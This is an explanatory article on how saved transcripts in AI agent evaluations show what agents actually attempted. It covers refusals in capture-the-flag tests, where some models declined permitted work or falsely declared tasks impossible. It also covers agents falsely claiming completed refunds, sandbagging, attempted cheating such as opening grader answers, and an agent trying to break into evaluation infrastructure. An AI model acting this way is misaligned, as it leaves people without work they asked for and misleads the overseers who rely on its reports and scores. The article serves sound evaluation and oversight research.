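# Saving transcripts in AI agent evaluations: how recorded runs support or undercut claims about what an agent attempted

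## How an agent evaluation runs and what its transcript records

An agent evaluation tests an AI agent, a language model that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. When the agent stops, a grader scores the run, usually as pass or fail. AI companies, government institutes and university researchers run these tests to judge what a model can do and how safely it does it. Most report a pass rate, the share of runs or tasks that the grader marked as solved. The software that runs the test can also save a transcript, a record of what the agent received, wrote and did.

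### One run, from instruction to score

Many cybersecurity evaluations use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says the flag is in a file that the model can reach only after other steps, such as writing a script or querying a server. The run that follows is invented, but its set-up comes from the institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of agents on 71 such tasks.

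The task belongs to a benchmark, a collection of tasks with their solutions and a marking rule. It gives the agent an encrypted file, which contains the flag, and the short program that encrypted it. The harness is the software that runs the test, keeps the record and calls the grader. Before the agent starts, the harness prepares the environment by starting a Linux machine, isolated from the evaluator's other systems, and copying the two files onto it.

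The model then receives a system message that outlines its role and a user message with the task instruction. It also gets five tools. One runs Python code, one runs shell commands, two turn compiled programs back into readable code, and the last submits a flag. The prompts, the tools and the loop that connects them to the model make up the scaffold. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold has to pick the commands out of that text and run them.

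The model's first reply contains some private reasoning (it should look at the program before the encrypted file), a line of commentary, and a tool call that prints the program. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output as a new message. Then it sends the conversation back to the model without the earlier reasoning, and the model writes its next reply. After two more rounds, the agent has worked out how to reverse the encryption. Its first script fails on a typing error, the second prints the flag, and the agent passes the flag to the submit tool. The grader finds that the string matches the stored answer, and the harness records a score of 1.

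If the string had been wrong, the run would have continued, because the UK AI Security Institute did not limit the number of guesses. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, when the conversation outgrew the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), or when the model had used 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If a reply contained no tool call, the scaffold inserted a short message encouraging the model to continue. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages.

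Coding tasks run in much the same way, with a different grader. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the benchmark SWE-bench Verified as an example. The agent gets a bug report from a public Python project, and the grader runs the project's tests on the agent's solution. The solution passes only if the failing tests now succeed and the existing ones still do.

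Anthropic calls a single run a trial, while the UK institute calls it an attempt, even if the agent never engaged with the task. It is safer to use "run" whatever the agent did and "attempt" only for a run in which the agent acted towards the goal, because a failed run and a failed attempt mean different things.

### Inputs, execution and outputs

A run's trajectory is the sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results that occurred in it. The transcript is whatever part of the trajectory the harness saved, and a log file stores transcripts together with settings, scores, errors and token counts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a full record into what the agent started with, the loop it ran in and what came out at the end, and traces each item to the component that produced it. The table below follows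 this division and adds some detail from common harness settings.

| Part of the record | Item | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instruction, constraints, starting files, expected answer | Benchmark (the agent does not see the answer) |
| Inputs | Prompts, tool definitions, stop conditions | Scaffold |
| Inputs | Any system prompt added at the model level | Model provider |
| Inputs | Limits on tokens, messages, time or cost | Harness, as the evaluator configured it |
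| Execution | Reasoning trace, commentary, tool calls | Model |
| Execution | Tool results and error messages | Environment, by way of the scaffold |
| Execution | Approved or rejected tool calls, retries, system faults | Harness |
| Outputs | Submission | Model |
| Outputs | Stop reason | Harness |
| Outputs | Grader's input, rubric and decision | Grader |

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, keeps most of these as separate fields. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for its log files, the record of each run has fields for the expected answer, the set-up script, the conversation, the limits in force, and the limit or error that halted the run. Each score can include the answer the grader extracted and an explanation. Inspect also saves a list of events alongside the conversation. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event* lists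 event types including model calls, tool calls with their arguments and errors, decisions to approve or reject a tool call, and commands run in the sandbox. Reviewers need these events because the conversation alone can omit what happened around the model, such as a request the harness had to resend.

Even this detailed record has gaps. Inspect cuts the output of sandbox commands to 100 lines in its event list. By default, it stores the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that failed. Some providers hide or summarise the reasoning trace, so the harness never receives the full text.

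The benchmark, scaffold and provider can each add text to what the model sees, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the full input can be hard to reconstruct. Tool results add more text. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, mention a case from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave the model a sign that it was in an evaluation. Researchers discovered this only later, and they could not have found it by reading the task instructions.

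How much of the record a reviewer needs depends on the claim. The record of the execution loop may be enough to show that an agent took some capable steps before it failed. To call a shortcut cheating, a reviewer also needs the full instructions and constraints, which define what the agent was not allowed to do. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision as well. A brittle matching rule or an LLM judge (a language model that applies a written rubric) can give a misleading score even when the agent's behaviour is clear from the transcript.

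### What the agent wrote and what happened

The final state of the environment is separate evidence from the transcript, and many graders check only the state. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says in its last message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

An agent's account of what it did and the final state it leaves often disagree. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The grader checks whether the final state matches the expected one, and 1,730 runs failed. In 616 of the failures, or 36 percent, the agent's closing message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, that had not taken place. In 753, the agent acknowledged that it could not finish, handed the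 customer over to a human, or stopped to ask whether to proceed. The remaining 361 were ambiguous. The score does not distinguish these groups, because every failed run received a zero.

Advani sorted the closing messages by searching for typical phrases. This method is crude, but it agreed with a hand check of 200 cases 91.5 percent of the time. A second data set, from a benchmark of everyday app tasks called AppWorld, doesn't require this search because agents enter "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. Advani kept only the agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Of their 1,879 failed runs with an entry, 1,425 were marked "success". The models in that set are much older, and the rate depends on the setting. On tau2-bench, agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, but in 3 percent of failed telecom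 tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

When an agent falsely claims to have issued a refund, a complete transcript often holds the evidence against the claim, because it contains no tool call issuing the refund. A reader may still not notice. Advani had five language models judge tau2-bench trajectories under several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as proof of completion. Checking the database is a more reliable way to find out whether the refund exists.

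The final state may also omit some of what happened, such as a file that the agent created and then deleted, or a command that a safeguard stopped before it ran. Records from outside the harness, such as network logs, can fill some of these gaps, especially where an agent acts beyond its test environment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the model-hosting company's own security monitoring detected an intrusion by an autonomous agent. The company reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events without knowing which model was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) linked the incident to one of its own model evaluations.

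### Four runs that score zero

In this invented example, four agents get the decryption task described above and are also told not to open the grader's files. All four runs end with a score of 0.

The first agent reads the program and tries several ways to reverse the encryption, but each produces gibberish. It submits two wrong guesses and keeps working until it runs out of tokens. The transcript records dozens of tool calls aimed at the flag and a stop reason of token limit, which together indicate a genuine attempt that failed.

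The second agent writes that it cannot help with breaking encryption, then enters the same sentence into the submit tool. The grader compares that sentence with the flag and finds no match. One model that the UK AI Security Institute tested used the submit tool to send its refusals in this way. An outright statement like this is a hard refusal. In a soft refusal, the agent stops engaging without such a statement, for instance by declaring the task impossible.

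In the third run, the shell crashes after the first command. Every later call, including those to Python, returns a timeout, and the agent spends its budget trying to get a response. The run scores zero, though the agent made no identifiable mistake. If the crash had ended the run, that zero would have depended on a setting. UK AI Security Institute documentation for Inspect describes an option to score runs that end in an error, and a way for a grader to mark a run as unscored, which keeps it out of the averages.

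The fourth agent works on the encryption for a while and then issues a command to open the folder that holds the grader's answer. An approval step rejects the command, and the agent finishes without a flag. Inspect would store both the command and its rejection. The environment's final state would look the same as if the agent had never tried, because the command never ran.

The pass rate across these runs is 0 percent, which is close to useless as a measure of ability. Only the honest failure is good evidence that an agent could not solve the task, and then only with that scaffold and budget. The refusal is evidence about the agent's willingness, the crash about the evaluator's equipment, and the rejected command about the agent's conduct, which a safety evaluator may care about more than the missing flag. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes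 that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why. Passing scores also don't show how an agent succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it, or may have copied the patch from the project's version history.

Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced and not the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate, and a grader that requires particular steps will fail those agents. This is sound advice about scoring, but it does not settle what evaluators can infer from a score. Anthropic's rule is not to take scores at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some of the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues add that a benchmark is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a success that depended on a shortcut may not recur in a different environment.

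Anyone who publishes or relies on an evaluation therefore has to separate the claims that the score can support from those that need the transcript. If the grader works, the score is enough to show that a given agent, with a given scaffold and budget, produced an accepted answer in 12 of 40 runs. An evaluator needs evidence of what happened during the runs to say that the agent tried but could not produce one in the other 28, or that it stayed within its instructions in all 40.

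## When a failed run counts as an attempt

To say that an agent tried and failed, evaluators need a definition of "attempt" based on what the agent did, because no one can infer its intentions from a transcript with certainty. Two reviewers should be able to apply the definition to the same transcript and reach the same result.

### Signs of an attempt

Under a workable definition, a run is an attempt if the agent took at least one action that would have brought it closer to the stated goal, had the action worked. The usual evidence is a relevant tool call, such as running the encryption program or opening the file with the bug. Written work on the goal, such as an analysis of the code, also qualifies, as does submitting a possible answer, even a poor one. The reviewer has to read the content each time, because a tool call may only deliver a refusal, which is not an attempt.

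This is a low bar, since an agent that opens one relevant file and then stops would meet it despite having done almost nothing. An evaluator may reasonably require more, as long as they set the rule before they see the scores.

For coding tasks, a script can check many of the signs of an attempt. *SWE-smith* (2025), a project that produces training data for coding agents, sorts runs that a step or cost limit cut short. If the agent changed no source file and ran no tests, the script labels the run "stuck at localization", meaning that the agent was still looking for where to make the change. If the agent ran tests but changed nothing, the script classifies it as stuck at reproducing the bug. If the agent did change source files, the script checks whether they include every file that the reference solution changes. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) records whether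 each run edited a file before it ended, and in which phase it stopped. These checks are easy to run and repeatable, but the lack of an edit is weak evidence that the agent made no attempt, because an agent may read thirty relevant files before it changes one.

Some records don't show whether an agent attempted an action, and a reviewer should be able to say so. *Fig* (2026), a system for drawing out behaviours such as sabotage between agents, has a rubric with separate entries for whether an agent attempted an action, whether the action happened and whether it had its effect. A rejected or failed try still counts as an attempt. The labeller leaves an entry null if the evidence is inconclusive, and a change in score or the agent's own report is not enough to fill it. Leaving unclear entries null also suits capability tests, where reviewers might otherwise record every unclear run as a failed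 attempt.

A yes-or-no label also loses some detail. Dubois and colleagues built a four-level rubric for agents on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. The levels range from earnestly trying to refusing persistently and never attempting the task. In between are agents that show some refusal but make meaningful progress, and agents that avoid the task without openly refusing. The rubric covers the whole transcript because a model can refuse at first and comply later. Before writing the rubric, the team had searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed some clear ones that used none of those words.

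### Hard cases

| Case | What the record contains | Attempt? | What the failure is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | A statement declining the task and no relevant work | No | Willingness |
| Soft refusal | Requests for help, advice to the user, tool calls that dry up | Only if relevant work came first | Willingness, persistence or ability |
| Early resignation | Relevant work, then a stop well before any limit | Yes | Ability and persistence together |
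| Provider filter block | A filter code or policy notice in place of a reply | Only if relevant work came first | The provider's safeguards |
| Missing tool | A sensible command, then "command not found" | Yes | The environment, at least in part |
| Token limit reached | Relevant work up to the limit | Yes | Ability within that budget |
| Deliberate underperformance | Relevant work and a wrong answer | Apparently | Unclear |

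Soft refusals cause the most disagreement, because an agent that declares a task impossible is sometimes right. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The agent should report that the job is impossible, but carry on with a matching task that is feasible. A reviewer who finds "this cannot be solved" in a transcript therefore has to check the environment before calling it a soft refusal, for example by looking for a file the agent says is missing.

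An agent that stops early may still have attempted the task. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, describe a run in which the agent made 37 model calls on a software vulnerability, formally declared itself finished with budget left, and failed. They classify this as an early finish after work, without a demonstrated refusal. To establish a refusal, their scheme requires visible text in which the agent declines all or a necessary part of the task for reasons of safety, policy or misuse. A keyword, a failed command, a missing submission or an early finish is not enough. *SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark of long coding tasks, has one label for agents that "Gave Up Prematurely" and another for agents stuck in a loop. An LLM judge assigns one main label to each failed run, and nobody has yet checked the labels against human readers' judgments. Such a check matters for the first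 label because "prematurely" implies that more work would have helped.

When a provider's filter blocks a reply, the model might have complied without the filter. The harness may record only a stop code, so a reviewer often cannot tell from the transcript what the model would have written. The block is still evidence about the service that customers get.

An agent that fails because its environment lacks a tool has still made an attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which installing missing Python packages raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10 percent. Reviewers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found other environment faults.

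Runs that reach a token limit are attempts too, but what the failure means depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a tight budget distorts the score if the benchmark is supposed to measure general hacking ability. If it measures one model with one scaffold and one budget, the limit is part of what it measures, and the remaining question is whether the result holds elsewhere. A budget limit can lower the score substantially. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) rescored completed Cybench runs by Claude Opus 4.8 as if each had stopped at 80 cents of spending. The pass rate fell from 74.4 percent to 55.6 percent, so roughly a fifth of all the runs would have looked like failed attempts even though they succeeded with more spending.

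The definition fails when an agent sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. Such an agent can make sensible tool calls, do plausible work and submit a wrong answer, which leaves every observable sign of an attempt. Sometimes the reasoning trace reveals the sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues quote a trace from OpenAI's o3 in which the model reasons that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty. Without such a passage, sandbagging is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell those from the harmless ones. Training the underperforming models on a single correct demonstration restored their full performance, but the same training sometimes improved harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.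 From transcripts alone, an evaluator can at most say that the runs look like genuine attempts.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag study shows how poorly a pass rate can reflect what agents attempted. The institute tested nine models from two developers, which it anonymised as A and B, and numbered each developer's models from oldest to newest (A1 to A4 and B1 to B5). The developers released them between February 2024 and May 2025, so all nine are now old. Each model attempted 71 tasks ten times, giving 710 runs per model and 6,390 in total. By score, progress was steady. The newest model from each developer solved 55 percent of the tasks at least once in ten runs, two to four times the share for models from early 2024.

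Reviewers first read transcripts of failed runs from ten tasks. They then used programs to measure the number and types of messages and the tool use across the whole set, searched for telltale phrases, and had another language model label individual messages in a subset.

The reviewers found the worst problem by looking at message counts. About 30 percent of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and in these, 95 percent of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually typed into the submit tool. B4 called that tool about 60,000 times in its 710 runs, an average of 85 per run. The scaffold made this worse because it set no limit on guesses and answered each wrong one with a message that invited another reply. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30 percent of runs, and called this a serious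 fault in the Institute's own results.

B4 also shows that counting tool calls without reading them can mislead. The institute had told the models to call a tool in every message. B1, B2 and B3 did so in fewer than 75 percent of their messages, and two agents fell below 50 percent, according to the institute's summary. B4's rate was close to 100 percent because it sent its refusals through a tool. A reviewer who saw only that figure would have ranked B4 among the most diligent agents. The type of tool was more informative. The reviewers plotted one failed run per model for ten tasks that no model solved, and B4 made almost no shell or Python calls on seven of them.

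A phrase search confirmed the hard refusals. The sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appeared in 30 percent of B4's transcripts and 10 percent of B5's, and 31 percent of B5's contained a notice that the request had broken the provider's usage policy. B5 was still one of the two models that solved 55 percent of the tasks. A task counted as solved if at least one of ten runs succeeded, so refusals in other runs of that task would not lower the score.

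Soft refusals were harder to find. In the manual reading, A1, B2 and B3 often worked on a task for a while and then stopped engaging. They claimed it was impossible, asked the user for help, gave the user instructions, or summarised their progress and made no more tool calls. B2 once thanked the user for participating and said goodbye. To check this impression, the reviewers measured the length of the commentary in each message. The median was nearly 1,000 characters for these three models and 100 or fewer for the others. On the ten unsolved tasks, the three models' long messages became more common as the run went on and coincided with gaps in tool use.

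The reviewers also gave GPT-4.1 one message at a time and asked whether it contained a given statement or its equivalent, such as a claim that the task cannot be solved with the information provided. The UK AI Security Institute had first tried whole transcripts, but the labels were less reliable. In failed runs on the ten unsolved tasks, 20 to 60 percent of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 claimed that the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The newest models, A4 and B5, rarely triggered these checks. This is weak evidence that B5 kept trying, because more than three quarters of its commentary messages were empty and the scan did not cover reasoning or tool calls. The scan would have missed runs in which B5 gave up without saying so.

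The institute lists several limitations. The manual reading followed no fixed protocol for sampling transcripts or recording features, so it cannot put statistical bounds on how common a behaviour was. The message scan covered only a subset of runs, and the reviewers spot-checked its labels without measuring its error rate. The 30 percent for B4 is therefore a minimum, and the institute has no figure for the share of runs that ended in a soft refusal. The institute also did not test which refusals a different prompt, a jailbreak or another scaffold would have removed. It thinks B4 might have scored much higher without refusals, but has not measured this.

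The institute also wrote that if B4 "didn't attempt a third of our tasks", it could not say whether the model could solve them. The evidence concerns a third of the runs, not a third of the tasks. If B4 refused three runs in ten on every task, the other seven would still provide some evidence about whether it could solve each one. If it refused all ten runs on 21 tasks, there would be no such evidence for those tasks. The plot of ten unsolved tasks suggests some clustering, but a table of refusals by task would show how the refusals were distributed.

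### How refusals change a pass rate

In the next example, the refusal share comes from B4 and the other figures are invented. An agent has 710 runs. It refuses in 213, passes in 142, and makes a genuine attempt that fails in the remaining 355.

The agent passed 142 of all 710 runs, or 20 percent, which is how often someone who gave it these tasks would have got a solution. Excluding refusals, it passed 142 of 497, or 28.6 percent, which is how often it succeeded when it engaged with the task.

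Neither is the pass rate the agent would have had if it had never refused. That depends on an unknown number, q, the share of the 213 refused runs that it would have passed:

(142 + 213q) / 710 = 0.20 + 0.30q

Without further evidence, the result could be anywhere from 20 percent, if the agent would have failed every run it refused (q = 0), to 50 percent, if it would have passed them all (q = 1). Reporting 28.6 percent as the agent's ability assumes that it would have passed the refused runs at the same rate as the others (q = 0.286).

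There is little reason to expect that, because models refuse requests that look dangerous, and how dangerous a task looks can be related to how hard it is. If the agent refused mainly advanced exploits, and would have solved 5 percent of the tasks it refused, its pass rate without refusals would be 21.5 percent. If it refused mainly simple tasks with alarming descriptions, and would have solved 60 percent of them, the rate would be 38 percent. The transcripts of the refusals would look the same in both cases.

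Repeated runs of a task can narrow the range. If the agent refused a task four times and engaged with it six times, the six results are a fair guide to how the other four runs would have gone. If it refused all ten times, there are no results to go on, and the range for those runs stays at its full width. In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 on 39 Cybench challenges, three times each, and it refused all 117 runs before making a single tool call. The score was 0 percent, the engaged pass rate was 0 divided by 0, and the bounds were 0 to 100 percent. The model's refusals depended heavily on the kind of task. On a set of defensive investigations, where the agent searches security logs for traces of an intruder, it had refusals in only 5 of 93 runs and earned 88.4 percent of the points.

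Kassianik and colleagues also provide a rough test of whether an engaged pass rate predicts what happens when refusals drop. They ran OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models on Cybench before and after their account passed an OpenAI verification scheme. The table shows the results, with the pass rate among unrefused runs calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Passes in 117 runs | Refusals | Pass rate, all runs | Pass rate, unrefused runs | Pass rate after verification, all runs |
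|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 9.4% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 72.6% |

Sol's original score greatly underestimated its ability, and its engaged pass rate of 100 percent overestimated it. The same was true of Terra, by smaller margins. The comparison was not controlled, since the dates differed and the provider's systems may have changed. Luna's plain pass rate also fell after verification, which fewer refusals cannot explain. Still, all three engaged rates were 13 or 14 points above what the models later achieved.

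Part of that excess comes from the counting rule. The study looked for refusals on Cybench only among failed runs, so excluding refusals can remove failures but never passes. Its detector also matched phrases of apology and inability, as well as policy, in any message without a tool call, and the first match normally ended the run. A run could therefore have been counted as a refusal because the agent wrote "I was unable to decode this", even if it would have tried again. This hardly matters for Fable 5, which made no tool calls in any run, but Terra averaged nearly 16 per run, so some of its 39 refusals may have come after real work.

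The engaged rate is easy to inflate for the same reason. In the invented example, if reviewers reclassify another 100 failures as soft refusals, the rate rises from 28.6 to 35.8 percent, even though the agent has solved no more tasks. An evaluator who publishes separate counts of passes, failed attempts, refusals and unclear runs lets readers check how much the result depends on the labels.

Bounds of this kind are also useful when runs are missing for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as lost transcripts. Zabihi and Pelaseyed compared ordinary models with versions that third parties had altered to refuse less. On one benchmark, they dropped two of 80 task variants because the test environment did not work. For one pair of models, the altered version scored 3.85 percentage points lower on the remaining 78. They showed that, whatever the results on the two dropped variants, it would have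 scored between 1.25 and 6.25 points lower on all 80. The uncertainty is small because so few variants were excluded, whereas in the example with 213 refusals it is larger than the score itself.

### Runs that end without a submission

Many harnesses automatically record whether a run ended in a submission, so that record is an attractive substitute for reading transcripts. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks, using it can substantially change a comparison between models, but it proves little about whether a model attempted a task. nilenso's *Reference Tables* analyse 1,460 runs on the benchmark by two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each run once on 730 tasks.

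Sonnet 4.5 resolved 319 tasks (43.7 percent) and GPT-5 resolved 265 (36.3 percent), a lead of about 7 points for Sonnet 4.5. But 107 of GPT-5's runs ended without a submission, compared with only 12 of Sonnet 4.5's. Among submitted runs, Sonnet 4.5 resolved 319 of 718 (44.4 percent) and GPT-5 resolved 265 of 623 (42.5 percent), a lead of about 2 points. Most of the gap in the headline score is therefore associated with how often each model's runs produced anything to grade.

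GPT-5 attempted the task in at least some of those 107 runs, even though it submitted nothing. Fifty-three ended in an error, 24 when a command timed out, 13 at the limit on total running time, 9 when the context window filled up and 7 over badly formatted output. One has no recorded reason. None of the recorded reasons means that the agent declined the task, and several suggest that it was still working when the run stopped. nilenso also counted 642 GPT-5 runs in which the agent edited source code. Since only 623 runs led to a submission, at least 19 of the unsubmitted ones contained edits. The number could be much higher, because some submitted runs may have had no such edits. The count also leaves out runs in which the agent only read and searched.

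The label "submitted" is just as loose. Only 443 of the GPT-5 runs contain a step where the agent used the submit command. In the other 180 or so, the harness apparently collected whatever changes existed when the run stopped, a feature of the SWE-agent scaffold that *SWE-smith* describes. For those runs, a submission shows only that the harness found changed files, not whether the agent considered its work finished. *Agentic Self-Awareness* avoids a related confusion by checking whether the agent or the harness wrote the report that a task is impossible, and gives no credit if the harness wrote it.

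Which of the two comparisons is fairer depends on why the runs ended. GPT-5 had unusual trouble with its tools. A fifth of its steps failed, and more than 90 percent of those failures were problems with the tool call itself. In 291 runs it called a patching command that did not exist in the environment, a habit nilenso attributes to the model's training with OpenAI's own coding tools. These failures should count for someone who plans to use GPT-5 with this scaffold, but they are largely noise for someone who wants to know how well it can fix bugs. Depending on how the unsubmitted runs would have turned out, GPT-5's score could be anywhere from 36.3 to 51.0 percent and Sonnet 4.5's from 43.7 to 45.3 percent, so the data do not show which model would score higher.

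*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported 41.8 percent for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and 43.6 percent for Sonnet 4.5, on nearly the same number of tasks and with the same scaffold. That gap is also about 2 points. Other settings may have differed, so the match could be a coincidence, but it fits the view that GPT-5's low score in the exit data was due in good part to how its runs ended.

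The same caution applies to newer agents. Zabihi and Pelaseyed looked at 41 cases from 2026 in which an ordinary model failed and its altered counterpart passed. In 27, the failed run had no submission, yet none of the 41 was labeled a refusal. Eighteen had used up their step budget, and 22 had no recorded finish.

### When a refusal should count as a failure

A refusal is a failure if the score is meant to predict what users will get. A company choosing an agent to investigate break-ins gains nothing from abilities the agent won't use, so it needs refusals counted as failed attempts. To be consistent, the score must also count other faults of the service. Kassianik and colleagues counted six runs of the model MiniMax M3 as failures after its provider's interface timed out or returned errors, because they wanted to measure the model and the provider together. Such a score applies only to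 the type of access tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4 percent for one account and 87.2 percent for the same account after verification, so a buyer can't tell from the model's name alone which score to expect.

Refusals should not count as failures if the aim is to estimate what a model could do with its safeguards removed. Governments and AI companies need this estimate to decide how strong the safeguards have to be, since an attacker may get around them with a jailbreak or a borrowed account, or by altering a model whose weights are public. If an evaluator scores refusals as failures, the safeguards lower the measured danger and so seem unnecessary. Refused runs are missing data for this purpose, so the evaluator can report bounds on the success rate or rerun the tasks in conditions where the model refuses less.

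Running them again is better, but it does not reveal a true score. Zabihi and Pelaseyed tested altered models labelled "abliterated", meaning that someone has tried to remove the part of the model that produces refusals. In four main comparisons, the altered and original versions solved 14 and 17 tasks, 19 and 17, 23 and 23, and 36 and 22, respectively. Only the last difference was statistically clear, and it reversed when other providers' versions of the models ran on the same 120 tasks. Altering a model may damage its abilities as well as remove refusals. There may also have been few refusals to remove. Judges labelled 650 runs by the original models and found no refusals, but they saw only excerpts, and for 296 runs the excerpts contained no text written by the agent.

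A refusal can make an agent look safer in a test than the evidence supports. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused the research tasks. An agent that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so the refused runs cannot support a claim that the agent works honestly.

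Inability has the same effect. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone, and counted safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to do anything useful separately. In 200 of the cases, the researchers removed the screenshots that the agents relied on. The average share of useless responses rose from 35.3 to 77.0 percent, and the share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0 to 4.1 percent. Reporting only the rate of unsafe actions would have made this look like an improvement in safety, when the agents had become less able to see the screen.

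## Attempts at forbidden actions that did not succeed

In the invented example above, an approval step stopped the fourth agent from opening the folder with the grader's answer. An agent that never tried to open that folder and also failed to find the flag would score the same zero. An evaluator could truthfully report that neither agent obtained the grader's answer, even though the fourth agent tried to. The difference matters for safety because the fourth agent would probably have read the answer without the approval step.

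Agents can also reach the same result through different reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators but then answers honestly produces the same outcome as one that never considers it. They also argue that a safety review may need only a few confirmed incidents. Reviewers can check a handful of flagged runs by hand, so missing a case does more harm than raising a false alarm.

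### Considered, tried, succeeded, understood

Accounts of forbidden actions often conflate four claims: that the agent considered the action, tried it, succeeded at it, and understood that it was forbidden. An agent that succeeded must have tried, but otherwise these claims can be true in any combination. For example, an agent can try something without any visible reasoning, or do it believing that the rules allow it.

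| Claim | Evidence for it | What can mislead a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Considered | A passage in the reasoning trace or commentary that weighs the action | Models do not write down everything, so a missing passage proves little |
| Tried | A tool call that would have advanced the forbidden action, had it worked, and instructions that put the action out of bounds | Ordinary exploration can look like the first step of an attempt |
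| Succeeded | The state of the target system, or its owner's records | The agent may misreport the result, or complete one step of a plan that fails |
| Understood | A rule or limit that covers the action, and signs that the agent applied it to this case before acting | The agent may think the rule does not apply, or may rationalise |

Kirgis and colleagues' list of findings from logs includes two cases from 2025 involving OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 considered underperforming on a capability test and then answered honestly. That run does not count as sandbagging, though the trace is evidence that the model had seen a reason to sandbag. In the other, o3 looked for a solution that had leaked in a task's metadata and did not find it, which still counts as an attempt to cheat.

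### Attempted cheating by five models

In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted failed attempts at forbidden actions in its own capture-the-flag tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that a model takes to reach its goal by a route the task was not meant to permit. The definition includes failed attempts and does not require an intent to deceive. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

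An LLM monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run, then labelled both the run as a whole and the individual actions. All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. AISI published the rates as a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
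| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance could move GPT-5.4's rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so the order of the three OpenAI models is weak evidence of real differences between them. The real margin of error is probably wider, because repeated runs of the same task tend to resemble each other. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

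AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. Both kinds of error matter. If F is the share of runs flagged, p the share of flags that are correct, and r the share of real cases that the monitor catches, then:

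real rate = F × p / r

GPT-5.4's published rate is 14.1 percent. If, hypothetically, 95 percent of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 80 percent of real cases, the real rate would be 16.7 percent. If 80 percent of its flags were correct and it caught 95 percent of real cases, the real rate would be 11.9 percent. The published rates are therefore lower bounds only if the monitor missed more runs than it wrongly flagged, which AISI's work on false alarms makes plausible.

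These are rates of attempts. AISI uses "successfully cheated" to mean that a model cheated and nobody caught it, so an agent that found a solution online would not count as successful if a reviewer noticed. The institute reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge those results contain no successful cheating.

Some attempts fail only because the target is well defended. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI says it could have succeeded if the institute's systems had been less secure.

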